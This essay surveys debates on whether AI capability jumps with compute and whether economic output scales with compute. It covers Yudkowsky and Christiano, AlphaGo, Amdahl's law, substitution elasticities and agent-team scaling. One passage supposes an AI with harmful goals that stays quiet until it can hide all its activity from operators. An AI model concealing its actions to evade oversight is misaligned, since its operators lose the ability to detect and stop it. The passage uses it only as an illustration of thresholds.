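The formula for increasing returns assumes that a company can make up for a weaker model by running more of it. This assumption may fail for the hardest tasks. A large enough increase in compute might produce a model that can do things its predecessor couldn't do with any number of copies or any amount of time. Most of the arguments for this come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an influential reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), and the two debated the question in writing in 2021.

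Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every tenfold increase in compute brings a jump in capability. That stronger claim would follow if his comparison between humans and chimpanzees reflected a rule about brain size, but he doesn't think it does.

### More minds, faster minds, larger minds or better ones

Someone with a fixed amount of computing power could use it to run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky ranks these investments informally as

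quantity < (size, speed) < quality,

where quality means the design of the mind, or the algorithms it runs. Hanson's economy of emulated minds uses only the investment that Yudkowsky thinks is weakest, so he expects Hanson's growth estimates to be too low. Hanson replied that he had left the other factors out of his model without thinking them negligible. Yudkowsky accepts that every model leaves something out, but he thinks this omission biases the result in a predictable direction.

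Making AI systems faster helps more than running more of them when each step of the work depends on the one before, as in a long proof. Similarly, in computer science, a fast processor can imitate ten slow ones by doing a little of each one's work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because the slow processors may have to wait for each other's results.

Even so, Yudkowsky didn't expect faster hardware to matter much, because the speed at which a chip performs steps in sequence had barely risen since 2004. Faster thinkers may also have to wait for equipment. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to share the same telescopes. He suspected this problem affects only some fields, because most laboratories close at night, which would make little sense if equipment limited progress more than researchers did.

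His argument for size is that if we split one processor into ten parts that can exchange only a little information, the parts can't do better than the original on any problem and do worse on many. He therefore doubts that ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the size would be an improvement, even though they would have twice as much brain in total. He admits that this involves a lot of handwaving. Human brain size correlates with general intelligence at about 0.3, but childhood nutrition and other factors could affect both.

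Design ranks first because better algorithms have usually done more for computing than better machines. In computer chess, for example, a current program on a ten-year-old computer plays better than a ten-year-old program on a current computer. Yudkowsky adds that no number of chimpanzees could match the intellectual output of one human.

Yudkowsky's evidence that adding more minds helps little is weaker. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online match against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and said this substantially weakens the evidence. The players also couldn't copy skills from their strongest member, as AI agents could. Yudkowsky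 thinks that adding scientists speeds up science very little, but he mostly blames human institutions for this and doubts that an AI spreading onto more hardware would have the same problem. So his ranking may underrate extra copies of an AI.

The ranking also doesn't directly show what more compute will do. New chips let a company run more minds or larger ones, but someone still has to find a better design. The distinction between size and design is less sharp than it was in 2013, because engineers now write the training method, and training produces the procedures the model uses to solve problems. A larger training run may produce better procedures, in which case more compute can improve the design as well as the size. This is probably the best reason to think compute alone could bring a jump.

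### What separates humans from chimpanzees

A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and humans can do things chimpanzees can't, such as travel to the Moon. If brain size explains this difference in ability, then a fourfold increase in compute was enough to produce it, and a tenfold increase should do even more.

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate, compares this with the earlier step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, when the number of neurons also roughly quadrupled but nothing dramatic happened. Alexander uses the two steps to illustrate Yudkowsky's view that most increases in size bring modest gains and one changes the world. Even if size alone explains what happened, only one of the two increases had a dramatic effect, which is a problem for the claim that every tenfold increase brings a jump.

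Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in their brains' algorithms. He argues that natural selection can change organ size quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement could turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into a modern human, the change should have taken much less time than it did. In the 2021 debate, he added that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. Christiano's side replied that elephants have fewer connections between their brain cells and need much of their brains to control large bodies.

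Yudkowsky argues that hominid brains grew because better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were worth little to the animal, its descendants would evolve smaller brains and use the energy elsewhere, but hominids evolved larger ones.

So the same fourfold increase in hardware might achieve very little with one set of algorithms and a great deal with another. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no fixed amount of compute at which a jump must occur, because better algorithms keep changing what the hardware can do. He says he knows relatively little about the returns to size. He thinks an AI design that already works could take off when somebody runs it on vastly more hardware, but he sees very little way to estimate how likely that is.

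He argues from the fossil record that greater intelligence doesn't always require exponentially more hardware, since the path from *Australopithecus* to humans didn't require a brain a hundred times as large. This is a fair reply to people who think the returns to *all* improvements must be tiny. But it doesn't show what hardware alone would have achieved, because the algorithms were improving throughout.

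Part of the gap also exists because there are many more humans than chimpanzees, and language lets humans build on each other's discoveries. If language was the threshold that mattered, AI systems that learn from human writing already benefit from it and can't gain it again by growing larger. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees who could pass on everything they knew would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also thinks that humans may have gained only a small part of what communication can offer, since we can't copy a complete skill from one person to another. He finds it hard to believe that all the important thresholds are behind us, which is reasonable, but we can't infer from it how much compute it would take to reach the next one.

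People still disagree about whether evolution is evidence at all. In one version of the analogy, training creates a process inside the AI that gains abilities much faster than training can add them, as human culture outpaced genetic evolution. Pope rejects that inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before the powerful one, because the worse version is easier to build. It would still be extremely useful, so it would already have transformed the economy before the powerful one arrived. Investors have a strong reason to pay for it. Anyone who could raise the money for an AI capable of taking over the world could have raised half as much six months earlier for a weaker one that would transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.

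Christiano's view still allows very rapid change. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Alexander, and Christiano predicts that it will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Alexander also reports that Christiano gives a sudden takeoff a probability of about one in three.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since chimpanzees are only slightly different from us and have built almost no technology. Christiano answers that natural selection favoured whatever helped chimpanzees survive and reproduce where they lived, not the ability to do science or design machines. Small changes could therefore have made them much better at technology, but selection didn't favour those changes. AI developers choose their models for usefulness, so he expects them to make such changes as soon as they can. Alexander compares chimpanzees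 to a company that makes excellent products but has no sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have hired salespeople years earlier.

Yudkowsky's response, which Alexander quotes, is that humans weren't selected for nuclear engineering either. Brains that evolved to make hand axes and outwit other humans were general enough for it. A fairly small change in design can therefore open up many fields at once, whatever selection favours. This shows that such changes exist, but not that developers will miss the intermediate versions, and Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight.

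Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is less sure that Christiano's answer succeeds. He asks whether simple changes could have made other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will really pursue every simple and powerful improvement. In his example, a skill that each generation copies correctly 90% of the time lasts about ten generations on average. At 95% it lasts about 20, and the same formula, 1/(1 − p), gives 100 generations at 99%. Culture becomes much more valuable over that range even though copying improves only slightly. A designer deliberately selecting for culture would see the same steep rise, so Christiano's point about what evolution was selecting for doesn't remove it. But the curve is smooth, and someone who measured copying accuracy could predict the rise.

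Ngo also thinks that researchers could spend years looking in the wrong direction. Once they found the right change, they could immediately apply it to all the chips they had bought in the meantime. The resulting jump in what compute can do would come from a new algorithm, and buying ten times as many chips wouldn't guarantee that anyone found one.

Surprisingly, Christiano gives brain size more credit than Yudkowsky does. He guessed that most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans came from size, or from changes like those already under way in other primates. Brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in primates and birds long before humans appeared. He estimated that if the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans extended to chimpanzees, they would be about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky thought this comparison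 unfair because people with such scores often have brain damage. He also said he would find intelligence less frightening if evolution had simply added more of the same, with predictable returns.

Christiano believes that size explains most of the difference and that progress was fairly smooth, while Yudkowsky believes there was a jump and attributes it to the algorithms. Neither believes that size caused a jump, which the claim about tenfold increases in compute requires.

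### When a small improvement has a large effect

Yudkowsky's more general objection is that similar technology needn't have a similar effect. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, he says, but they haven't had 10% of our impact on the world. Similarly, a year before Bitcoin, nobody had used 95% of its ideas to create a currency with a tenth as many transactions.

These examples show that a nearly complete technology can fall well short of the full effect, but not how often it does. Christiano thinks such failures are rare for important technologies, because the first version is usually poor. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly, but it didn't matter much until others had greatly improved it, and by then many people were working on aeroplanes. He accepts that the atomic bomb comes closer to a jump than almost any other technology. But it took years and tens of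 billions of dollars to build, and the country that built it already accounted for about a third of the world's munitions spending.

Alexander compares the argument to crossing a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. Even if there have been three cliffs so far, we would want specific evidence before believing that the biggest cliff is in the next mile. Past jumps in capability show that another is possible, but they don't make one likely at any particular point.

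Yudkowsky's better argument is that a small gain in an AI's ability could produce a large change in what happens if it crosses a threshold in the outside world. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when testing and approval take years. A car that can drive itself in 99% of situations is worth little if it still needs a driver for the rest. An AI with harmful goals that could hide 95% of its activity might do nothing suspicious, because its operators would notice the other 5% and stop it, but it might act if it could hide everything.

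Yudkowsky also describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Adding uranium slightly raised k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. When k is below 1, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. When k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

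The comparison would apply to AI if each improvement helped the system find the next one. Alexander doubts that there is such a sharp dividing line, since an AI that consistently improves itself at all is already above it in some sense. Fermi also saw the reactor's threshold coming, having calculated in advance which layer of uranium would be enough.

Thresholds of this kind would have the same effect if the last small gain came from better software, so they aren't evidence that capability itself jumps with compute. When there are many thresholds, their combined effect also tends to be more gradual. Christiano points out that chip factories, solar panels and data centres face fewer legal obstacles than medicine or housing, so AI could have large effects there first. Change is more likely to be abrupt when a single threshold applies to a whole field, as when one regulator decides whether driverless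 cars may use the roads.

### AlphaGo and the chess engines

Yudkowsky's favourite recent example of a jump is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky doesn't remember anyone in the field announcing a year beforehand that programs were about to overtake the professionals. Christiano had to work out how far AlphaGo was from the previous trend.

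Go players measure differences in strength in stones, named for the extra pieces a weaker player gets at the start. Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. Christiano estimates that the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, gained about eight more.

He then repeated the calculation with Elo ratings, which are based on the results of games. The later program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had previously improved by about 200 points a year. That is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings that were probably too high, Christiano settled on about ten years, a large concession from his initial estimate of about six.

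Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure, because people can search through possible measures afterward until they find one that makes past progress look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

They also disagreed about the cause. Christiano attributed it to low spending on Go programs before DeepMind, a large laboratory, began working on them. Individual programmers had written most of the earlier ones. Chess had received far more attention, and its engines improved along a fairly steady curve. Yudkowsky guessed that the chess record would show one rise around Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, and another when DeepMind's programs arrived. But he had no strong opinion, and he couldn't recall anyone remarking on a break in the trend.

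If Christiano is right, surprises of this kind should become rarer as companies spend more on AI, because they will already have tried the obvious improvements. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive project could still come from an area of the field where nobody had spent much before. Large total spending leaves fewer such areas but doesn't rule this out.

In Christiano's first calculation, the later AlphaGo program was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, and compute explained about three of them. He also thought that the gains from giving AlphaGo more compute had been fairly predictable. Go is therefore good evidence that progress can jump over *time* when a rich laboratory brings new methods to a neglected problem, but poor evidence that capability jumps when someone uses ten times as much compute with the same methods.

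### What to expect from the next tenfold increase

The smooth views imply that enough copies of the existing model could do its successor's work, whether returns are proportional or increasing. The jump view predicts that a model with ten times the training compute will routinely complete some tasks that the existing model almost never completes, no matter how many attempts it makes or how long it reasons. For those tasks, no amount of inference compute could replace the extra training compute, so the exchange rate c would have no finite value.

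Researchers could test this by taking tasks that a new model has just mastered and giving its predecessor ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much inference compute. If the older model's success rate rises steadily, the smooth views are right about those tasks. If it stays near zero, the new model has gained a capability that running more copies of the old one can't supply. Both models would have to use the same algorithms, because otherwise the new model's advantage could come from better design rather than more compute.

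One tenfold increase with no such gap would refute the claim that *every* tenfold increase brings a jump. It would be much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's own view, because he doesn't say which increase will matter. Suppose we start with even odds between a world with no jumps and one in which each tenfold increase has a one-in-five chance of bringing a jump. Four increases in a row without a jump would happen 41% of the time in the second world, so seeing them should lower its probability only from 50% to 29%.

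This makes the view hard to test, as Christiano complained during the debate. He asked Yudkowsky to make predictions in advance if he wanted later events to count in his favour. They eventually agreed to bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky thought an early win was somewhat more likely than Christiano did, and Alexander suggested moving a little towards Yudkowsky's view if it happened. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. This is some evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace of progress, but fast, smooth progress would have produced the same result.

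## The case that output rises more slowly than compute

More chips don't help a company whose work is held up by something computing can't produce. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however well AI designed the drug. A factory needs steel and electricity. At a software company, the few dozen people who decide what to build can read only so many proposals in a day. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that computers can invert matrices, a common step in scientific calculations, very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

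If inputs like these stay fixed while compute doubles, output should less than double. Agents may also duplicate each other's work, but this argument would hold even if they never did.

### When part of the work can't be sped up

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a calculation that they can share. Suppose a fraction f of the original working time can't be shortened, and the rest goes s times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole job then goes

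1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast. If a program takes 100 hours, and ten of them go to human approval, agents that work twice as fast cut the total to 55 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. Agents that work ten times as fast cut it to 19 hours, or 5.3 times as fast. Even if the agents finish instantly, the ten hours of approval remain, so the company can never finish the program more than ten times as fast.

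This ceiling applies to one program. If the company starts many programs at once, its total output depends on why the ten hours are fixed. If they are a waiting period, a hundred programs can go through it at the same time, so the delay doesn't limit how many the company finishes in a year. If they are the working hours of a few people who are already busy, those people limit the company's output however many programs it starts.

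### How easily compute replaces other inputs

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by one per cent. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and the plentiful input's share of income shrinks. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* illustrates this with farming, which machines made so productive that it now accounts for only 1–2% of the American economy. If σ is above 1, the plentiful input's share grows, as the share of textiles did when Britain mechanised spinning and weaving.

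Economists often use a production function in which σ stays the same at every scale:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here C is compute, P is another input, such as laboratories, and a is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes C^a × P^(1 − a). The table shows what happens if both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, and only compute grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after doubling compute | Output after ten times the compute | Output with unlimited compute |
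|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.16 times | No ceiling |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 times | 5.5 times | No ceiling |

At first, 1% more compute raises output by 0.5% in all three cases. After compute has grown tenfold, a further 1% raises output by 0.09% if σ is 0.5, but by 0.91% if the inputs are perfect substitutes. Output differs little between the cases after the first doubling, so the effects of small increases in compute are poor evidence about the effects of large ones.

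Amdahl's law is the case where σ is 0.5 and the weight on the fixed input is f. A lower σ makes the limit stricter. When σ is zero, extra compute adds nothing once the fixed input is fully in use.

### What unlimited AI would add to today's economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, output is multiplied by

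(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of gross domestic product (GDP). If σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by slightly under a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its present level if σ is 0.75.

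They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Recent studies of how easily equipment replaces workers mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than those estimates, which also count the gain from giving machines new tasks. They also point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3% more recently even though chips improved enormously, as expected if σ is below 1.

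The falling share is good evidence about computers that became better at roughly the same tasks, but weaker evidence about AI, because in Jones and Tonetti's model machines earn a larger share when they take over new tasks. The figures also come from data published in 2024, before most of the current spending on AI chips.

Low values of σ still allow rapid growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets σ at 0.5 and considers an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15% a year. Faster research contributes very little, partly because physical tasks hold it back and partly because the model omits some ways research speeds up automation.

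The model by Korinek and colleagues applies the same elasticity to AI and human performances of one task, such as reviewing a contract. Extra AI reviews are then worth less and less unless people also do more reviews. This assumption seems too strict wherever clients would accept either kind of review, and it lowers the estimated gain from AI. Korinek and colleagues also leave out advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

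### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that people change the world by physical means, and that intelligence can at best make those means fully efficient. A smarter controller helps a car factory waste less metal, but the machines still have a top speed. They use the term "intelligence saturation" for the point at which more intelligence adds almost nothing.

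They divide the economy by whether work requires a physical presence, so surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching count as physical even though they require thought. Anything people can do remotely belongs to the intelligence sector. They put about 30% of workers in the physical sector, based on how many need to use their feet or legs at work. Counting everyone in a manual occupation would raise this to 44%.

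Each sector combines labour with its own kind of capital, and AI capital means effective compute. The constant-elasticity formula then combines the two sectors, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.6 and a weight of 0.2 on the physical sector. Because σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling as AI grows and physical production stays fixed. With the baseline numbers, once AI does all the intelligence work, doubling AI capital multiplies output by about 1.4 and increasing it tenfold multiplies output by 2.2. No increase in AI capital can multiply output by more than about 3.2.

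The ceiling follows from the value of σ, and there would be none if σ were above 1. Kording and Marinescu took their value from studies of equipment and labour in American manufacturing, because nobody has measured σ directly for physical and intelligence work. The height of the ceiling depends heavily on the weight, which they chose for illustration. Across the weights they tried, the maximum gain varies from about 1.9 to 6.9 times.

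Their evidence on the returns to intelligence comes from several fields:

- Among the top three per cent of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. A famous study of children with IQs above 140 tested and rejected two future Nobel prize winners.
- Research productivity, measured as progress per researcher, has fallen by 8–10% a year across the fields that economists have examined.
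- Computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth.
- Generative AI sped up some tasks by 15–56%, but in a survey from late 2024 it saved American workers as a whole only 1.4% of their time.

The findings on IQ compare individual people, so they show little about what a company could do with a million extra workers. Falling research productivity is more relevant because the number of researchers did grow, although new ideas may have become harder to find for reasons unrelated to physical limits. The last two findings concern machines that could do only a small part of most jobs. The machines' limited abilities could equally explain those findings, and these abilities have improved a great deal since 2024.

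### When physical work costs more to automate

Restrepo's result that output becomes linear in compute depends on computers taking over physical bottlenecks as well as cognitive ones. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, keeps the same basic formula but makes physical work far harder to automate. Moravec's paradox is that mathematics is fairly easy for machines, while things people do without effort, such as walking through a cluttered room, are hard for them.

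In his example, replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ operations if the work is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical. People can supply a billion hours a year, so computers can do all the cognitive work once they perform 10²³ operations a year, but it isn't worth using them for physical work until they reach 10³⁰. Compute starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22% annually, so it reaches 10²³ after about 11.5 years and 10³⁰ after about 92.

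In the example, cognitive and physical work have equal weight and σ is 1, so doubling compute raises output by only 41% during the 80 years between the two dates. Returns become nearly proportional again only when computers do most of the physical work too. If that work takes a finite amount of compute, the bottleneck only delays proportional returns. If some essential physical task can never be automated, proportional returns never come back, though output still has no ceiling because σ isn't below 1.

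The dates depend on compute growing slowly. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, as Li found for the raw compute of the world's AI chips, the same two levels would be about 2.4 and 19 years away. Better algorithms for controlling robots would shorten the wait further. However, the calculation covers only the computing that robots need, not building them. Kording and Marinescu report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, much more slowly than the cost of AI.

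Thompson and colleagues support their warning about the cost of AI with an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do. People would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Moving people to the scarce work

When AI takes over cognitive jobs, the people who did them can move to work that is still scarce. Epoch AI estimates that workers could do 34% of American job tasks remotely, and assumes that half the people whose remote work AI takes over move to other tasks. Even if σ is only 0.5, GDP roughly doubles when AI increases the amount of remote work by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

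Most of that gain would occur without anyone changing jobs. If the other 66% of work stayed fixed, the ceiling would be 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times current output. Moving half the displaced workers to that work would raise the ceiling to about 1.9 times, and moving all of them would raise it to 2.3. Nobody would then be left to move, so moving workers can raise the ceiling only once.

Epoch AI considers a much higher σ more likely. With σ at 10, the same increase in remote work makes the economy more than ten times as large. Epoch's main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic, when roughly a third of American workers shifted to working from home but GDP fell by only about 9%. Epoch argues that GDP should have fallen much more if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work.

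But accountants who worked from home during the pandemic were still doing accounting. Most people who stocked shops, nursed patients and grew food kept working in person, so the pandemic didn't show that cognitive work could replace theirs. Epoch AI acknowledges another possible explanation, that many office jobs had always been suitable for remote work, but replies that AI could then take over more of the economy. This would raise the ceiling, but it wouldn't show that σ is above 1.

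Epoch AI also uses studies of how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones, which mostly give values between 1 and 3. The comparison is loose because many skilled workers, such as surgeons, have to be physically present. Epoch AI's pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from the choice between food and other goods, and is close to Kording and Marinescu's baseline.

### When the fixed share shrinks

Estimates of the fixed share usually describe how people work now, and a company with cheap AI would reorganise the work. Suppose doctors spend a quarter of their day with patients, and AI can do everything else. Amdahl's law then limits them to four times as many patients. But a record of a doctor's day doesn't show how much of that time good treatment needs. If AI could halve each visit by asking some of the questions beforehand, the limit would be eight times as many patients. Similarly, if a radiologist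 can safely leave the reading to AI, a law that requires them to sign every report may fix only the few seconds that signing takes.

The table applies Amdahl's law to work with different fixed shares.

| Share of work that can't be sped up | Speed if the rest goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
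| 5% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| None | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | None |

More compute moves a company to the right along a row, but only a change in the fixed work moves it down to another row. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, expects such changes because companies will direct their research at bottlenecks, where improvements earn the most. Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent research directed at particular tasks, since it has a single stock of ideas that improves every task. Better tools for the people who do the scarce work would also help, and making those people twice as fast would double the ceiling.

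Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that grows quickly with investment. Digital workers raise the ceiling on output only if they can do the bottleneck tasks. Otherwise they add to inputs that are already abundant, and output approaches the same ceiling sooner.

Kording and Marinescu accept that robots might take over much physical work, but reply that their two sectors could be renamed the human domain and the machine domain, and the formula would still apply. It would, but each advance in robotics would shrink the human domain and raise the ceiling. Kording and Marinescu think the human domain is unlikely to disappear altogether, because complex robots are expensive and regulation is possible.

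Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that σ stops mattering once machines also perform the weak-link tasks, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti agree that full automation removes the ceiling, but expect it to take longer. In their faster simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. If machines eventually do every task, income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In their slower simulation, which follows the history of American business as a whole, these two cases look the same for about 75 years.

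## Do twice as many AI agents get twice as much done?

Even when compute is the only limit on the work, new agents may add less than earlier ones did. Much depends on whether each agent has its own task. The work of agents serving separate customers adds up almost by definition, but if 20,000 agents are all looking for the same bug, most of their work may be wasted.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes a project made up of separate jobs. OpenAI and two partners had data on how disrupting particular genes affects mouse brain cells, and they gave each of several thousand agents one gene to investigate. The agents finished in 32 minutes, while the researchers estimated that people taking one gene at a time would need months to a year. A single agent with the largest workload cited 11 scientific references, and the team cited more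 than 700. In blind comparisons, human experts preferred the team's reports 75% of the time. Because each agent could study its gene without waiting for the others, twice as many agents could have covered about twice as many genes. The findings are leads that biologists still have to test.

### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to put several agents on one problem is to let each try it separately. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

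1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 have a 63% chance and 200 have an 87% chance. The second hundred attempts use as much compute as the first hundred but add much less, because the first hundred have often already solved the problem.

Returns fall differently when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a test has four equal groups of problems, and a single attempt at a problem succeeds 10% of the time in the easiest group and 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time in the others.

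| Attempts at each problem | Share of problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

After the first few attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 25 percentage points, because it brings roughly one more group within reach. The return is logarithmic even though the agents don't interfere with one another.

Bradley Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). A model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each, when only one had to succeed. This is an average elasticity of about 0.2. Without an automatic check, the researchers chose an answer by majority vote or by another model's scores, and the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts.

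Choosing the right answer from many attempts is hard. Suppose 1% of attempts reach the right answer, 5% make the same tempting mistake, and the rest give scattered answers. More attempts make it more likely that at least one is right, but they also make it more likely that a vote will pick the mistake. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, so one success in 10,000 attempts is enough. But a company that has to pay people to read 10,000 programs to find the one that works may gain nothing.

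### What happens when the agents work together

Agents that communicate can divide up the search and tell each other what has failed, so they should waste less effort than agents working separately. But they also have some problems that separate agents don't.

Copies of one model tend to misread the same evidence in the same way. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment at the company NTT Research in which each agent saw one part of a hidden flag and the group had to work out the country. Among groups of 4 to 128 agents, accuracy peaked at 16 and then declined. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while a group of 64 split between two answers. Among teams of eight, a mixture of two OpenAI models did better than eight copies of either. This was a single artificial task, partly with old models, so 16 is not a generally best group size. But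 the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that extra agents at worst add nothing.

Some steps also have to wait for others. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are complete. If a project takes 1,000 hours of work and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 100 hours, ten agents might finish it in 100 hours, but a thousand agents can't finish any sooner. Chai scores a team on the share of steps it completes and on the best result among them. A large team could do well on the first measure by completing many short chains without getting any further along the longest one. Faster agents would get through the longest chain in less time, which is why Yudkowsky prefers faster agents to more agents.

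Larger teams also have to work harder to keep everyone informed. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 20 agents form 190, so if every pair has to confer, doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of conversations. A manager can reduce this number, but then has to read everyone's work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that a single agent has its whole history in one memory, while a team has to compress that history into messages and loses some of it. They cite earlier work in which agents' pictures of their shared environment overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

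### The parallel-work penalty

Economists summarise all these losses in one formula:

effective labour = N^λ.

N is the number of workers on the job at once. Economists call the exponent λ (lambda) the "stepping on toes" parameter. It is usually between 0 and 1, and at 1 the workers don't get in each other's way. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* quotes Ord's estimate that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Ord notes that this is very close to economists' estimates for teams of people.

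| Agents | Effective labour if λ is 0.5 | If λ is 0.7 | If λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 10,000 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, relays Ord's example of a team of four agents that needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked at the same time, they could finish in about half the time. The formula gives this result when λ is 0.5, because four agents then do the work of two. A company that wants a job that takes one agent four days done in two has to pay for eight agent-days instead of four.

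I would be wary of the bottom row of the table.

It assumes that λ stays the same at every team size, which implies that a large enough team could finish any project in a minute. That can't be right for work with a long chain of dependent steps, so λ has to fall eventually.

### When dividing the work helps

The study by Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the most careful comparison of ways to organise agents. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 180 configurations, with the same tools and instructions throughout. A single agent competed against four kinds of team:

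- Independent agents work separately, and the system combines their results at the end.
- In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and puts the results together.
- In a decentralised team, the agents talk directly to each other.
- A hybrid team has a manager, but its members can also talk among themselves.

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with a single agent on financial analysis, web browsing, planning in a game and ordinary office work. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.9% higher than the single agent, which Kim and Liu explain by noting that different agents could look at revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. Decentralised teams gained 9.2% on web browsing. In the planning game, where the steps depend on each other, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

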